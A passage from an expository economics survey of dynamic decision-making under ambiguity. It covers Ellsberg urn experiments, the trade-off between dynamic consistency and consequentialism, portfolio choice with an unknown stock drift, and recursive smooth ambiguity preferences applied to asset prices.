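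His title refers to a choice among three properties a modeller might want: full generality in the attitudes to ambiguity that the model can represent, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. A modeller can have any two in full or, as he puts it, "a little bit of each". On the urn, in a model with full generality and consequentialism, the agent bets on red after learning that the ball is not yellow, and pays to avoid learning it. In a model with full generality and dynamic consistency, the agent who learns this bets on black if a yellow ball would have paid and on red if it would not. To have both consistency and consequentialism, the modeller must exclude the usual pair of choices from this tree.

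Recursive models, which value plans backwards from the end, take this last course, and their defenders can fairly say that the charge of inconsistency does not apply to them. Savochkin and colleagues give a two-stage formula for such a model. The agent first computes what each bet will be worth to her once she learns that the ball is not yellow, which is $47.94 for red and $45.66 for black under Bayesian weights. She then treats that amount as a sure payoff if the ball is not yellow, with $100 if it is, and applies φ to the uncertainty about how likely each event is. The plan to bet on red is then worth $64.53 in advance and the plan to bet on black $62.91, so she prefers red at both dates.

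The drawback of this agreement is that her choice in advance depends on whether there will be an announcement. If there is none, she values "black or yellow" at $66.67 and chooses it as before. She would therefore pay about $2.14 to prevent the announcement. Commitment does not help her, because she values hearing the announcement while bound to bet on black at only $62.91. The recursive model thus answers the charge of inconsistency but not the charge of information aversion. Siniscalchi's defence against the second charge does not apply to the recursive agent, because it assumes that an agent judges a plan only by its payoff in each state.

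In his contribution to the exchange, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that the literature has not shown the usual choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and argues that robust choice may legitimately depend on context and so violate the standard consistency conditions.

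### What people do in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested the dynamic urn on people. Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, gave Ellsberg's two choices to 106 economics undergraduates, 44 in interviews and 62 in writing. The prize was a hypothetical 1,000 French francs. Seventy students, or 66%, made the usual ambiguity-averse choices. The experimenters then told the students that the ball was not yellow and asked them to choose between red and blue, the other remaining colour in this urn. Of the 70, 42 chose red and 17 chose blue, while 11 were indifferent or could not decide.

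The experiment compared two ways of updating a set of priors. One applies Bayes' rule to every prior, which leads to a bet on red. The other, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the priors that gave "not yellow" the highest probability, which here are those with no yellow balls. Blue then has a chance of 2/3 and is the better bet. The results favour the first rule by more than two to one. They are weaker evidence about dynamic consistency, because a student who chose blue may have been using maximum likelihood or following the plan implied by an earlier choice of "blue or yellow", and a single question after the announcement cannot distinguish the two.

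In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) had ninety people in Mannheim choose between both pairs of bets, for €4 each. The subjects then made both choices again, supposing that the drawn ball was not the colour shared by the second pair. Once that colour is ruled out, the two pairs present the same choice. A consequentialist must therefore answer them alike, while a dynamically consistent subject must repeat the original answers. The researchers excluded six people who reported no confidence at all in one of their choices, treating them as indifferent.

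Of the remaining 84 subjects, 65 satisfied consequentialism (77%) and 27 satisfied dynamic consistency (32%). Among the 46 who were ambiguity-averse, 35 satisfied only consequentialism, 6 satisfied only dynamic consistency, and 5 satisfied neither. Part of the overall difference comes from the design, since a person answering at random would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time. But among subjects who were not ambiguity-neutral, 79% were consequentialist and only 12% were dynamically consistent, below the 25% expected from random answers.

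A weakness of this test is that the information was hypothetical. Each question had its own draw, and for the later questions the experimenters redrew whenever the excluded colour came up. No subject therefore held a bet that could have paid on the excluded colour and then lost that possibility. Subjects who think such lost possibilities should count had little reason to stick with their plan in the later questions, so the measured rate of dynamic consistency may be too low.

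In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) used real information. Their 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet €10 on a card from a bag of 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown split between blue and yellow in both groups. Subjects first chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even gave exactly 67 winning cards, whatever the split, while choosing red for both gave 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even, and subjects chose again.

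The parity gives no information about the proportion of colours, so Bayes' rule leaves beliefs about it unchanged, but the announcement removes the hedge. A separate bet on a similar bag, with no earlier stage, was the benchmark for consequentialism.

| | Ambiguity-averse (51 people) | Ambiguity-neutral (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Violated dynamic consistency | 47% | 21% |
| Violated consequentialism | 26% | 21% |

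The overall rates were 66% for dynamic consistency and 73% for consequentialism, an apparently much smaller difference than in Mannheim. But 43 subjects had chosen red for both parities, which has one fewer winning card than the hedge. They could keep to red after the announcement and count as consistent without facing the conflict. If these choices do not count, dynamic consistency falls to 39% overall and to 18% among the ambiguity-averse. In the version that Dominiak and colleagues published in 2012, these figures are 32% and 15%. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who chose the hedge. After the announcement, 17 of them switched to red and 4 kept to their plan. Among ambiguity-neutral subjects who had chosen the hedge, only two (10%) switched to red.

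In both experiments that could separate the two properties, ambiguity-averse subjects gave up dynamic consistency more often than consequentialism. Neither design shows how they planned. Subjects in Rotterdam did not know that they would choose a second time, so they could not foresee a change of mind, pay to prevent it or resolve in advance to ignore it. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that sorts subjects into resolute, naive and sophisticated planners. It also rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of them, so the smooth model's agent, who updates her beliefs perfectly and differs from an expected-utility agent only in φ, does not describe most people in such experiments well.

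Kops and Pasichnichenko tested the refusal of information in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (2023). They found that information can have a negative value when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible, as it does in the urn. The value people placed on information was correlated with their ambiguity aversion. Neither a wish to avoid complexity nor doubts about the reliability of the information could explain the results.

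The stakes in the urn and card experiments were small or hypothetical. In Rotterdam, the mistake of choosing red twice cost five cents on average, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that some subjects may not have thought the hedge worth working out. But a larger penalty would push some ambiguity-averse people into the ambiguous bets and hide the attitude under study. The experiments also don't test whether people would stand by their choices after seeing that they conflict, which is what Al-Najjar and Weinstein disagreed with Siniscalchi about. To find out, an experimenter would have to show subjects their reversals and let them revise either the plan or the later choice.

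## An investor who does not know a stock's average return

The agents in the bet and urn examples each made one choice after one piece of news. An investor saving for a fixed date can change her holdings at any moment, so she may disagree with her earlier plan repeatedly before then. Her problem can also be solved exactly, so we can calculate what each way of handling the disagreement costs her.

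### The investor's criterion

A stock earns an average of θ a year more than a safe account, where the constant θ is called the stock's drift. Its price S, measured relative to the safe account, follows dS/S = θ dt + s dW. Here s is the volatility, the standard deviation of one year's return, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The investor can estimate s closely from a few months of frequent prices, but estimating θ takes far longer. If the volatility is 20%, even 25 years of prices leave a standard error of four percentage points in the estimate of θ. She therefore treats s as known and each possible value of θ as a model.

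*Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* (Balter, Mahayni and Schweizer, 2021) gives this investor a normal prior over the drift, with mean m and variance v (a number here, not the utility function v of the first section). She values her final wealth by a nested certainty equivalent. Within each model her utility is x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is her relative risk aversion, and across models she uses the same function with a in place of r. She is ambiguity-averse if a is greater than r and ambiguity-neutral if they are equal.

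Her strategies depend only on time. She decides what share π_t of her wealth to hold in the stock at each date t, and she does not revise this schedule when prices move. Under any model, the logarithm of her final wealth then has a normal distribution, which gives both certainty equivalents a simple form. Let T be the number of years until she needs the money, P the integral of π_t over those years, and Q the integral of π_t². If she starts with wealth x, the logarithm of her certainty equivalent under model θ is

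ln x + θP − ½ r s² Q,

and the logarithm of her nested certainty equivalent is

ln x + mP − ½ r s² Q − ½ (a − 1) v P².

The s² term is the penalty for risk, and the v term is the penalty for not knowing the drift. The factor is a − 1 instead of a because uncertainty about a growth rate also raises average wealth, which offsets one unit of aversion.

If she holds a constant share π, then P = πT and Q = π²T. The penalty for risk therefore grows in proportion to the horizon T, while the penalty for an unknown drift grows in proportion to T². Good and bad years partly cancel out, but a drift lower than she thought reduces her return every year. She therefore judges the same stock differently with ten years left than with two.

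### Keeping the plan or solving again

For a given P, Q is smallest when the share is constant, so the commitment plan holds the same share throughout:

π = m / ( r s² + (a − 1) v T ).

If she knew the drift, v would be zero and the share would be m/(r s²), the solution Robert Merton published in 1969. Balter and colleagues describe their commitment strategy as resembling Merton's.

Suppose m is 5%, s is 20% and v is 0.0025. The prior then has a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the drift has about a one in six chance of being negative. Let r = 2, a = 9 and T = 10, and let her start with €100. If she knew the drift was 5%, she would hold 62.5% of her wealth in the stock. Under the commitment plan she holds 0.05/(0.08 + 0.20), or 17.9%.

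Eight years later, two years remain. If she solves the problem again with the same prior, T − t replaces T, and the best share is 0.05/(0.08 + 0.04), or 41.7%. A naive investor, who does not foresee this, solves the problem again at every moment and follows each solution only for that moment. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a shareholder whose inconsistency comes from how he discounts the future.

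The naive investor's stock share starts at 17.9% and ends at 62.5%. By the criterion she used at the first date, this path is worth €101.40 and the commitment plan is worth €104.57, so she loses more than two thirds of what the stock could have added. With a horizon of 14 years, the naive path would be worth €99.80, and by the same criterion she would have done better never to buy the stock.

### Consistent planning

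The usual remedy for an agent who cannot commit to her future choices comes from the economist Robert Strotz, whose 1955 article *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* dealt with people whose tastes change over time. Strotz, as quoted by Siniscalchi, says the agent should choose "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". She correctly predicts her later choices and takes the best current action given them. Siniscalchi calls this consistent planning and applies it to ambiguity.

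His example again uses the three-colour urn, with amber, blue and green in place of red, black and yellow. The agent has maxmin preferences and updates each of her priors. She can take a safe option that pays ½ if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green, or she can wait to hear whether the ball is green. If it is, she receives 1; otherwise, she bets on either amber or blue for a prize of 1.

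```
choose now --+-- safe option: 1/2 if amber or blue, 1 if green
             |
             +-- wait --+-- green: 1
                        +-- not green --- choose --+-- bet on amber

+-- bet on blue
```

The best plan in advance is to wait and then bet on blue, for an expected payoff of 2/3. But as before, she will switch to amber when she hears that the ball is not green, so waiting means betting on amber later, a plan whose lowest expected payoff is 1/3. A consistent planner therefore takes the safe option, whose lowest expected payoff is 1/2. A naive agent waits, intending to bet on blue, and ends up betting on amber, the worst of the three plans.

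The investor can reason in the same way, with each moment's self taking the holdings of all later selves as given. Let P_t be the integral of the shares that she will hold from date t to the end. If she holds the share π for a brief period starting at t, her log certainty equivalent changes at the rate

mπ − ½ r s² π² − (a − 1) v P_t π.

The best choice is π_t = (m − (a − 1) v P_t)/(r s²). At the horizon P_t is zero, so the final share is m/(r s²). Working back from there gives the equilibrium strategy

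π_t = m/(r s²) × exp( −(a − 1) v (T − t)/(r s²) ).

The share starts at 5.1%, well below the commitment share, because the first self knows that her later selves will together hold the equivalent of 23% in the stock for ten years. If the drift turns out to be low, all of those holdings will lose money together. This possibility adds a penalty that cuts the effective return on a small additional holding from 5% a year to about 0.4%, which justifies a share of only 5.1%.

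| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Value at year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment plan | 17.9% | 17.9% | 17.9% | 17.9% | €104.57 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 5.1% | 17.9% | 37.9% | 62.5% | €103.15 |
| Naive strategy | 17.9% | 27.8% | 41.7% | 62.5% | €101.40 |

Balter and colleagues also find that the consistent strategy becomes gradually riskier. They show that an investor who commits to a plan will, from some date onwards, wish she had followed the consistent strategy. In the example, that date comes after about five and a half years, when the rest of the commitment plan becomes worth less to her than the rest of the consistent strategy.

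Some of this conflict does not come from ambiguity aversion. When a = r = 2, the investor is ambiguity-neutral and the commitment share is 47.6%. Solving again at year 8 raises it to 58.8%, although an expected-utility agent should not want to change her plan. The share rises because she still uses her year-0 prior at year 8, without updating her beliefs about the drift on eight years of prices. The incomplete update in the urn example caused a reversal in the same way. To find out how much of the conflict is due to ambiguity aversion, we have to let the investor learn.

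### Learning the drift from the price

Let R_t be the stock's total return above the safe rate up to date t, found by adding up the returns over many short periods. Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior for the drift, with

variance v_t = 1 / ( 1/v + t/s² ) and mean m_t = v_t ( m/v + R_t/s² ).

Mathematicians call this calculation filtering, because it extracts a hidden quantity from noisy observations, and m_t is the filtered drift. In the example, s²/v = 16, so the prior carries as much weight as 16 years of prices. After eight years, the investor's estimate puts a weight of two thirds on her original 5% and one third on the average return she has seen. If the stock returned an average of 11% a year, her estimate rises to 7%, and if it lost an average of 1% a year, her estimate falls to 3%. The standard deviation of her beliefs falls only from 5 to 4.1 percentage points, so most of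 the ambiguity remains.

Guan and colleagues study an investor who learns in this way and can base her holdings on the date, her wealth and the price. They call the strategies of Balter and colleagues, which depend only on time, "very restrictive". Their equilibrium results hold for any prior with thin enough tails, and they solve the normal case completely.

Their definition of an equilibrium has to deal with the fact that a single moment has no effect on final wealth in continuous time. They therefore give each self control over a short interval. Let J(t, π*) be the value at date t of following the candidate strategy π*, and let π^h be the strategy that follows some other rule π from t to t + h and then returns to π*. The candidate is an equilibrium strategy if, at every date, for every level of wealth and price, and for every alternative π,

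limsup ( J(t, π^h) − J(t, π*) ) / h ≤ 0 as h shrinks to zero.

In other words, no self gains at a positive rate from a brief deviation if her later selves go on as before. Guan and colleagues take this approach from *On Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, by Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2017).

An expected-utility investor can solve her problem with a single value function, which gives the best expected utility she can reach from each date, wealth and price. With a curved φ, one function is not enough, because the investor must apply φ to the expected utility under each model separately. Guan and colleagues therefore keep a function V_θ for every possible drift θ, which gives the expected utility of following π* if that drift is the true one. At every moment, π* must maximise the posterior average of the product of φ′(V_θ) and the rate at which the current holding changes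 V_θ. The later self used the same kind of weights, φ′(V_θ), in the bet after the signal. Each self therefore acts on her own current preferences, and the equilibrium does not restore the planner's weights.

### One myopic demand and two hedging demands

The amount of money the equilibrium investor holds in the stock, with a safe rate of zero, is

[ m_t E(φ′V_x) + Cov(φ′V_x, θ) + s² E(φ′V_xy) ] / [ −s² E(φ′V_xx) ].

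Here V means V_θ, the averages are taken over the posterior, and the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to her wealth x and the logarithm of the price y. The denominator measures how fast the value of an extra euro to her falls as she gets richer, scaled by the risk of the stock. Guan and colleagues split the formula into three demands, one for each term in the numerator.

The term with m_t is the myopic demand. It is what an investor would hold if she considered only the volatility and her current estimate of the return, ignoring her doubt about that estimate and the fact that it will change.

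The covariance gives a hedging demand for the uncertainty about the drift. If the investor holds the stock, she expects to be richer in models with a high drift, so an extra euro adds less utility there, and a concave φ further reduces the weight of those models. The covariance is then negative, and she holds less stock. Her later holdings already expose her to the drift, so buying more stock now would widen the gap between her outcomes in good and bad models.

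The last term is a hedging demand, which arises because she learns about the drift from the price. A rise in the price changes her wealth and also raises her estimate of the drift, which changes what her later selves will hold. V_xy measures whether a higher estimate makes an extra euro more or less valuable to her.

If φ is linear, the equilibrium strategy is the optimal strategy of an expected-utility investor, and the two hedging demands add up to the single one in the older literature. This settles the question left open by the time-only strategies, because it shows that an ambiguity-neutral investor is dynamically consistent when she learns from prices and can plan to respond to them. Any inconsistency that remains in that setting comes from the curvature of φ.

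### The normal prior in closed form

To get an explicit solution, Guan and colleagues use different functions from Balter and colleagues. Utility is exponential, −exp(−kx)/k, where k is the investor's absolute risk aversion, so her holding in euros does not depend on her wealth. They set φ(y) = −(−y)^α/α, which is concave if α > 1, linear if α = 1 and convex if α < 1. The parameter α measures her aversion to model uncertainty relative to her aversion to risk, as the ratio a/r does for the power functions.

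The equilibrium holding is then the myopic demand multiplied by a factor that depends only on the date:

(1 + h_Z + h_β) × m_t / (k s²),

again with a safe rate of zero. The number h_Z is the demand that hedges the unknown drift and h_β the demand that hedges changes in the estimate, each as a fraction of the myopic demand. The holding is proportional to the filtered drift, so she buys more after good returns and sells after bad ones.

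In the ambiguity-neutral case, the factor reduces to v_T/v_t, the posterior variance she will have at the end divided by the one she has now. This makes it easy to check that she will not want to revise her plan. Suppose she solves the problem from scratch at some date t, using her current estimate m_t and variance v_t and the remaining T − t years. Her new plan starts with a holding of m_t/(k(s² + (T − t)v_t)). This equals m_t v_T/(k s² v_t), the holding in her original plan. Her holding changes as time passes and returns arrive, but only as she planned.

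Guan and colleagues estimate their parameters from the S&P 500 index between January 2017 and December 2021. The prior mean is 17.2% a year, the volatility is 19.2%, and the standard deviation of the prior is 12.1 percentage points. With these values and a two-year horizon, their formulas give the following demands at the first date.

| α | Attitude to ambiguity | h_Z | h_β | Total holding, as a share of the myopic demand |
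|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | seeking | −26% | −4% | 70% |
| 1 | neutral | −44% | 0% | 56% |
| 2 | averse | −67% | +3% | 37% |

Ambiguity aversion lowers the total holding, almost entirely through h_Z. The holding approaches zero as α grows without limit but never changes sign, so the investor never sells short a stock whose estimated return is above the safe rate. The sizes in the table depend heavily on the wide prior. If its standard deviation were five percentage points, as in the earlier example, an ambiguity-neutral investor with the same volatility and horizon would hold 88% of the myopic demand.

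### The puzzle about convex φ

In the numerical results, h_Z falls as the prior widens when α lies between 0 and 1. This looked wrong to Guan and colleagues at first. φ is convex for these values of α, so the investor is ambiguity-seeking, and a wider prior ought to make the stock more attractive to her. When α is negative, φ is also convex, and h_Z does rise as the prior widens.

They resolve the puzzle with the formula in money, which applies φ(u(x)) to each model's certainty equivalent. With their functions, φ(u(x)) is exponential with absolute aversion kα. It is concave when α is positive, so the investor dislikes variation in her certainty equivalent across models. She is indifferent to that variation when α = 0 and seeks it when α is negative.

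A convex φ therefore means that she dislikes uncertainty about the model less than she dislikes risk, not that she likes it. In the table, the investor with α = 0.5 cuts her holding by 26% because she does not know the drift, while the ambiguity-neutral investor cuts hers by 44%. She is called "ambiguity-seeking" because her cut is smaller. The power investor with r = 2 and a = 1.5 also counts as ambiguity-seeking, although the factor a − 1 is positive and every increase in v makes her worse off.

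### Objections to the equilibrium strategy

Judged at the first date, the equilibrium strategy cannot do better than the commitment plan, which is the best plan available then. In the ten-year example the difference is €1.41, nearly a third of what the stock could have added. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) reports the same ranking for an investor who weighs average wealth against its variance, another criterion that leads to inconsistency.

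The loss increases with the horizon. Over one year, the commitment plan is worth €101.26 and the equilibrium strategy €101.24. Over 30 years, the investor would hold a stock share of 7.4% under the commitment plan but start with about 0.03% under the equilibrium strategy. Someone saving for a pension would hold almost no stock for many years, only because she expects to hold too much of it near the end. This is a strange recommendation, although it depends on the assumption that she learns nothing from prices.

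Whether the loss is a fair objection depends on whether she can commit to a plan. If she cannot, the plan worth €104.57 is not available to her, and the alternative is the naive path at €101.40. If she can, she should commit to that plan. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) makes this point about a planner who invests on behalf of other people. Commitment is plausible there because the planner can write the strategy into a contract at the start, whereas a private saver can usually log in and sell. By her preferences at the first date, our investor would pay up to €1.41 for such a contract, but she would want to get out of it for the last four and a half years.

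The investor's committed strategy is no longer a simple fixed share once she can respond to prices. *The continuous-time pre-commitment KMM problem in incomplete markets* (Guan, Liang and Song, 2022) solves for the committed strategy in that case. Bäuerle and MacKay (2026) do so for a mean-variance investor who gives separate weights to market risk and to ambiguity about the drifts of several stocks.

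Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and much of the later literature treats the equilibrium as the solution of a game between them. Siniscalchi cites the complaint that this abandons the ordinary economic idea of a single person who makes choices. This approach also makes sophistication, the ability to predict one's own later choices, a belief that nobody can observe.

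Siniscalchi answers the complaint about the unit of choice by defining sophistication through one person's preferences at one date, over whole decision trees as well as individual plans. In the tree with the amber, blue and green balls, suppose she prefers a version in which only the blue bet is available after waiting to one in which only the amber bet is, but is indifferent between having both bets available and having only amber. She prefers blue, yet places no value on being able to choose it later, so she must expect to choose amber. An observer can learn this from her choices among trees at the first date, without treating her as several people. Siniscalchi proves that sophistication in this sense, together with some auxiliary axioms, implies consistent planning for any model of choice and any updating rule.

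A game can also have several equilibria. With time-only strategies there is only one, because the condition on π_t determines the last share and then, working backwards, every earlier one. With learning, the main theorem of Guan and colleagues shows that a strategy which meets certain conditions is an equilibrium, but it does not rule out others. For a normal prior and an ambiguity-averse investor, the equations for their strategy have only one solution, so only one equilibrium has that form, though equilibria of other forms remain possible. An investor who faced several equilibria would have to guess which one her later selves would follow, because the definition of equilibrium does not determine this.

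In a tree with finitely many choices, consistent planning handles the problem with a tie-breaking rule. A later self who is indifferent between two actions takes the one her earlier self prefers. Siniscalchi states this rule as a separate axiom because a definition of sophistication that also covered ties would bring back a version of the sure-thing principle in almost every common model of choice. That would rule out the usual urn choices, which consistent planning was meant to accommodate.

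## Building the value backwards: recursive smooth ambiguity

A consistent planner keeps her preferences and makes plans that allow for her later selves' disagreement. The model that Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2009 removes the disagreement by changing how she values a plan. She applies φ to what can happen between one date and the next, starting at the last date and working back, rather than to the whole plan at once. Economists call these preferences recursive smooth ambiguity preferences.

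### One period at a time

Let c be the agent's consumption after history h, let s be what she may observe at the next date, and let V(h) be the value she gives to the plan from h onwards. Then

V(h) = u(c) + β φ⁻¹( Σ_θ μ(θ | h) φ( Σ_s P_θ(s | h) V(h, s) ) ).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. She has already computed V(h, s), the value of the plan from the next date onwards if she observes s. The inner sum averages these values using model θ's probabilities for the next observation. She applies φ to each model's average and takes the mean over her Bayesian posterior. Applying φ⁻¹ converts this mean back into units of utility, giving the certainty equivalent of everything that follows. She discounts this by β, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the utility of what she consumes now.

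In the original formula, V_θ was the value of the plan, through to its end, under model θ. Here V(h, s) has no subscript θ, because once the agent has observed s, she values the rest of the plan with a single number, using her posterior at that point. A model now affects the value at h only through the probability it gives to each of the next observations.

Her preferences are dynamically consistent because V(h) rises whenever any V(h, s) rises, provided she thinks s possible. The self at h therefore wants V(h, s) to be as large as possible, as does the self who has seen s. Payoffs after other observations enter V(h) through other terms, so consequentialism holds too. The argument does not depend on the size of the posterior weights, so it still holds when she updates by Bayes' rule.

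Hayashi and Miao (2011), in *Intertemporal substitution and recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, give axioms for a wider class of preferences that contains this formula. Five of the seven also hold for recursive expected utility:

- After every history, her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.
- Her ranking of futures does not depend on what she consumes today.
- Her ranking of plans that involve only risk does not depend on the past.
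- She obeys the usual independence axiom for lotteries.
- If two plans give the same consumption today and one continues better after every possible observation, she prefers that one today. This is dynamic consistency.

The other two axioms concern bets on which model is true, such as a bet that a trick coin is the kind that favours heads. Under the first, she ranks these bets by expected utility. The second links these bets to prospects that resolve within one period. Each model implies a lottery for such a prospect, and she ranks the prospect as she would rank a bet that gives her, whichever model is true, the lottery that model implies.

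None of the seven conditions relates her beliefs after one history to her beliefs after another. Bayes' rule comes from a further condition, which Hayashi and Miao extend from Klibanoff and colleagues. It applies when her consumption is constant, and it concerns the rate at which she would give up consumption today for a little more after some future history. This rate must equal the discount factor for the periods in between times the probability of that history under her current posterior. Under a technical condition on the models, this requirement is equivalent to Bayesian updating. The bet after a signal was a special case, because the planner and the later self both used the Bayesian weights at L = 0, where wealth was constant.

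One criticism of the axioms about bets on models is that nobody can observe such preferences in a market, because investors bet on stock prices, not on the true distribution behind them. Larry Epstein also argued that a person who makes Ellsberg's choices about the colour of a ball should make similar choices about the composition of the urn, which expected utility over models excludes. Hayashi and Miao answer that such bets are a modelling device and can be offered in a laboratory, and they give a second set of axioms without them. Under those axioms, an ambiguity-averse agent treats a two-stage lottery differently from a single lottery with the same overall odds, which Hayashi and Miao concede may not appeal as a standard of rational choice.

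### The two-model bet again

The bet pays only at the end, so consumption before then drops out and β can be 1. Utility is linear and φ is the logarithm, as before. After the favourable signal g, the agent's best bet is still L = 1/3, with a certainty equivalent of €101.43. After the other signal she has €100. One step back, those two amounts are all that she looks at:

under G: 0.8 × 101.43 + 0.2 × 100 = 101.15
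under B: 0.2 × 101.43 + 0.8 × 100 = 100.29

The square root of their product is €100.72. A larger certainty equivalent after g always raises this figure, so the best bet to plan in advance is the one she will want after g. She plans L = 1/3 and keeps to it.

| Bet size L | Whole plan, original formula | Whole plan, recursive formula | What remains after g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
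| 1/3 | 101.11 | 100.72 | 101.43 |
| 25/24 | 102.06 | 93.35 | 86.87 |
| 5/4 | 101.98 | 40.00 | 0 |

The same plan, with the same payoffs, beliefs and φ, is worth €101.11 by one formula and €100.72 by the other, so the two formulas represent different preferences. The difference is much larger for the bet of 25/24, which was the best plan and is now worth less than not betting. Its averages are 89.49 under G and 97.37 under B. The bet makes money under G, but G is now the worse model because she is more likely under G to reach a position she values at only €86.87.

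The recursive agent also overlooks hedges. In an earlier variation, the unfavourable signal brought €200 under G and €50 under B, and the planner refused the bet because it would have widened the gap between the models. The recursive agent replaces these amounts with their certainty equivalent after that signal, €65.98. A bet of 1/3 still gives the highest certainty equivalent after g, and raising it raises her average under both models, from 93.20 to 94.34 under G and from 72.78 to 73.07 under B. She therefore plans that bet here too, although it slightly widens the gap between the two averages.

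An agent who holds the original preferences has little reason to adopt the recursive ones, since by her own standard the recursive plan is 95 cents worse than the one she wanted. The stronger defence is that the recursion describes a different person, who evaluates next year's uncertainty separately, so that it cannot offset the uncertainty she faces now. Data on single choices cannot rule that person out, because the two formulas rank plans identically when all uncertainty resolves in one step.

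### Separating three attitudes

In the recursive formula, the curvature of u measures both the agent's dislike of risk and her reluctance to let consumption differ between dates, though the two need not go together. If the investor has power utility x^(1−r)/(1−r) with r = 10, and her consumption grows by 2% a year with certainty, she will accept this path only if the interest rate exceeds her own rate of impatience by about 20 percentage points. At a lower rate she would borrow to consume more now. Real interest rates are far lower than this, so a modeller who uses strong risk aversion to explain stock returns predicts interest rates that are much too high.

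Hayashi and Miao separate the attitudes by using three functions:

V(h) = W( c, v⁻¹( Σ_θ μ(θ | h) v( u⁻¹( Σ_s P_θ(s | h) u(V(h, s)) ) ) ) ).

The second argument of W is the nested certainty equivalent, applied to next period's value instead of money. The function u governs risk aversion, v governs the attitude to uncertainty about models, and W governs the willingness to shift consumption over time. If u and v are the same, her posterior and the models' probabilities combine into one predictive distribution, and the formula becomes the recursive utility of Epstein and Zin. As ambiguity aversion grows without limit, the formula approaches a recursive form of maxmin.

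Ju and Miao (2009), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, choose power functions for all three. As in the investor's problem, u has the exponent r and v has the exponent a, so the agent is ambiguity-averse when a exceeds r. For consumption c now and a certainty equivalent y of the future,

W(c, y) = [ (1 − β) c^(1−ρ) + β y^(1−ρ) ]^(1/(1−ρ)).

A higher ρ makes her less willing to shift consumption. With these functions, doubling consumption at every date and in every state doubles the value of the plan, so the numerical problem can be solved without tracking the level of consumption.

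They had tried the simpler recursion first. With a power function for φ, that recursion is undefined when r exceeds 1, because utility is then negative. An exponential φ always works, but values then scale with consumption only when u is the logarithm, and the computation becomes much heavier. Hayashi and Miao report that the version without the three-way separation needed somewhat implausible parameters to explain the high average return on stocks.

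### Stock prices when nobody sees the regime

Ju and Miao apply these preferences to an economy with a single representative consumer. Consumption growth has a high average in booms and a low average in recessions, with random noise around both, and the economy switches between the two regimes with fixed probabilities. A leverage parameter sets how strongly dividends respond to consumption growth, and dividends also have noise of their own. The consumer does not see the regime. She infers it from past data by Bayes' rule and is averse to the ambiguity that remains. Because the regime can change at any time, she can never be sure which regime she is in, so her ambiguity does not fade as it would if she were learning a constant.

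Stock prices reflect what she thinks an extra unit of consumption is worth in each regime. Compared with a consumer for whom a = r, she multiplies her posterior weight on a regime by y^−(a−r), where y is her certainty equivalent of the future in that regime. Suppose y is 5% lower in a recession and a − r = 7, as for the investor with r = 2 and a = 9. If she thinks a recession has a probability of 0.5, she values assets as though it were 0.59. A probability of 0.1 becomes 0.14, and 0.9 becomes 0.93. The distortion is largest when she is unsure. After a long boom, a few months of bad news move her from near-certainty to doubt, so she demands a higher return for holding stocks as the news worsens.

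The calibrated model matches the average safe rate and both the average and the volatility of the excess return, which is the return of stocks over safe assets. It also produces several patterns that economists had found hard to explain together. Stock prices are high relative to dividends in good times, excess returns and their volatility are higher in bad times, and excess returns tend to reverse. Bayesian learning without ambiguity aversion had only small effects.

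Matching the averages is weak evidence, because an extra preference parameter that is not directly observed gives the model more room to fit them. The cyclical patterns are better evidence, since they come from movements in the posterior. But the exercise does not measure how probable the observed data are under the model, and it cannot distinguish these preferences from others that also make investors pessimistic in bad times. It does show that researchers can solve the recursion with dynamic programming and compare the results with data.

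### News that arrives early

The recursive agent values the same payoffs differently if she learns about them in a different order. Suppose she has no choice to make and holds a ticket whose payoff depends on a fair coin toss and on which of two models, G or B, is right. She still thinks the models equally likely. The ticket pays €150 if the coin lands heads and G is right, €66.67 if it lands heads and B is right, and €100 if it lands tails.

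If she learns everything at once, her expected payoff is €125 under G and €83.33 under B, and the ticket is worth €102.06. If someone instead announces the toss an hour before the ticket pays, she faces €150 or €66.67 after heads, which she values at €100, and has €100 after tails, so the ticket is worth exactly €100. She would therefore rather not hear the announcement, even though she cannot act on it. An ambiguity-neutral agent values the ticket at €104.17 in both cases, and a maxmin agent who considers both models values it at €83.33.

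If the agent could place her bet after the signal through a broker who opens the envelope and settles the bet at once, the problem would take place in one step. She would choose 25/24 and value the plan at €102.06 instead of €100.72. The recursion stops her from changing her mind, but she still wants to avoid information, as she did with the three-colour urn.

One reply is that the timing of news is part of many problems. A company reports its profits each quarter, and an investor cannot choose to hear a decade of them in one announcement. This is reasonable for a single application, but it means that a φ estimated from quarterly data does not have the same meaning in a monthly model, because shorter periods leave less uncertainty in each step for φ to act on. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, design their discrete-time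 examples so that they can take the continuous-time limit.

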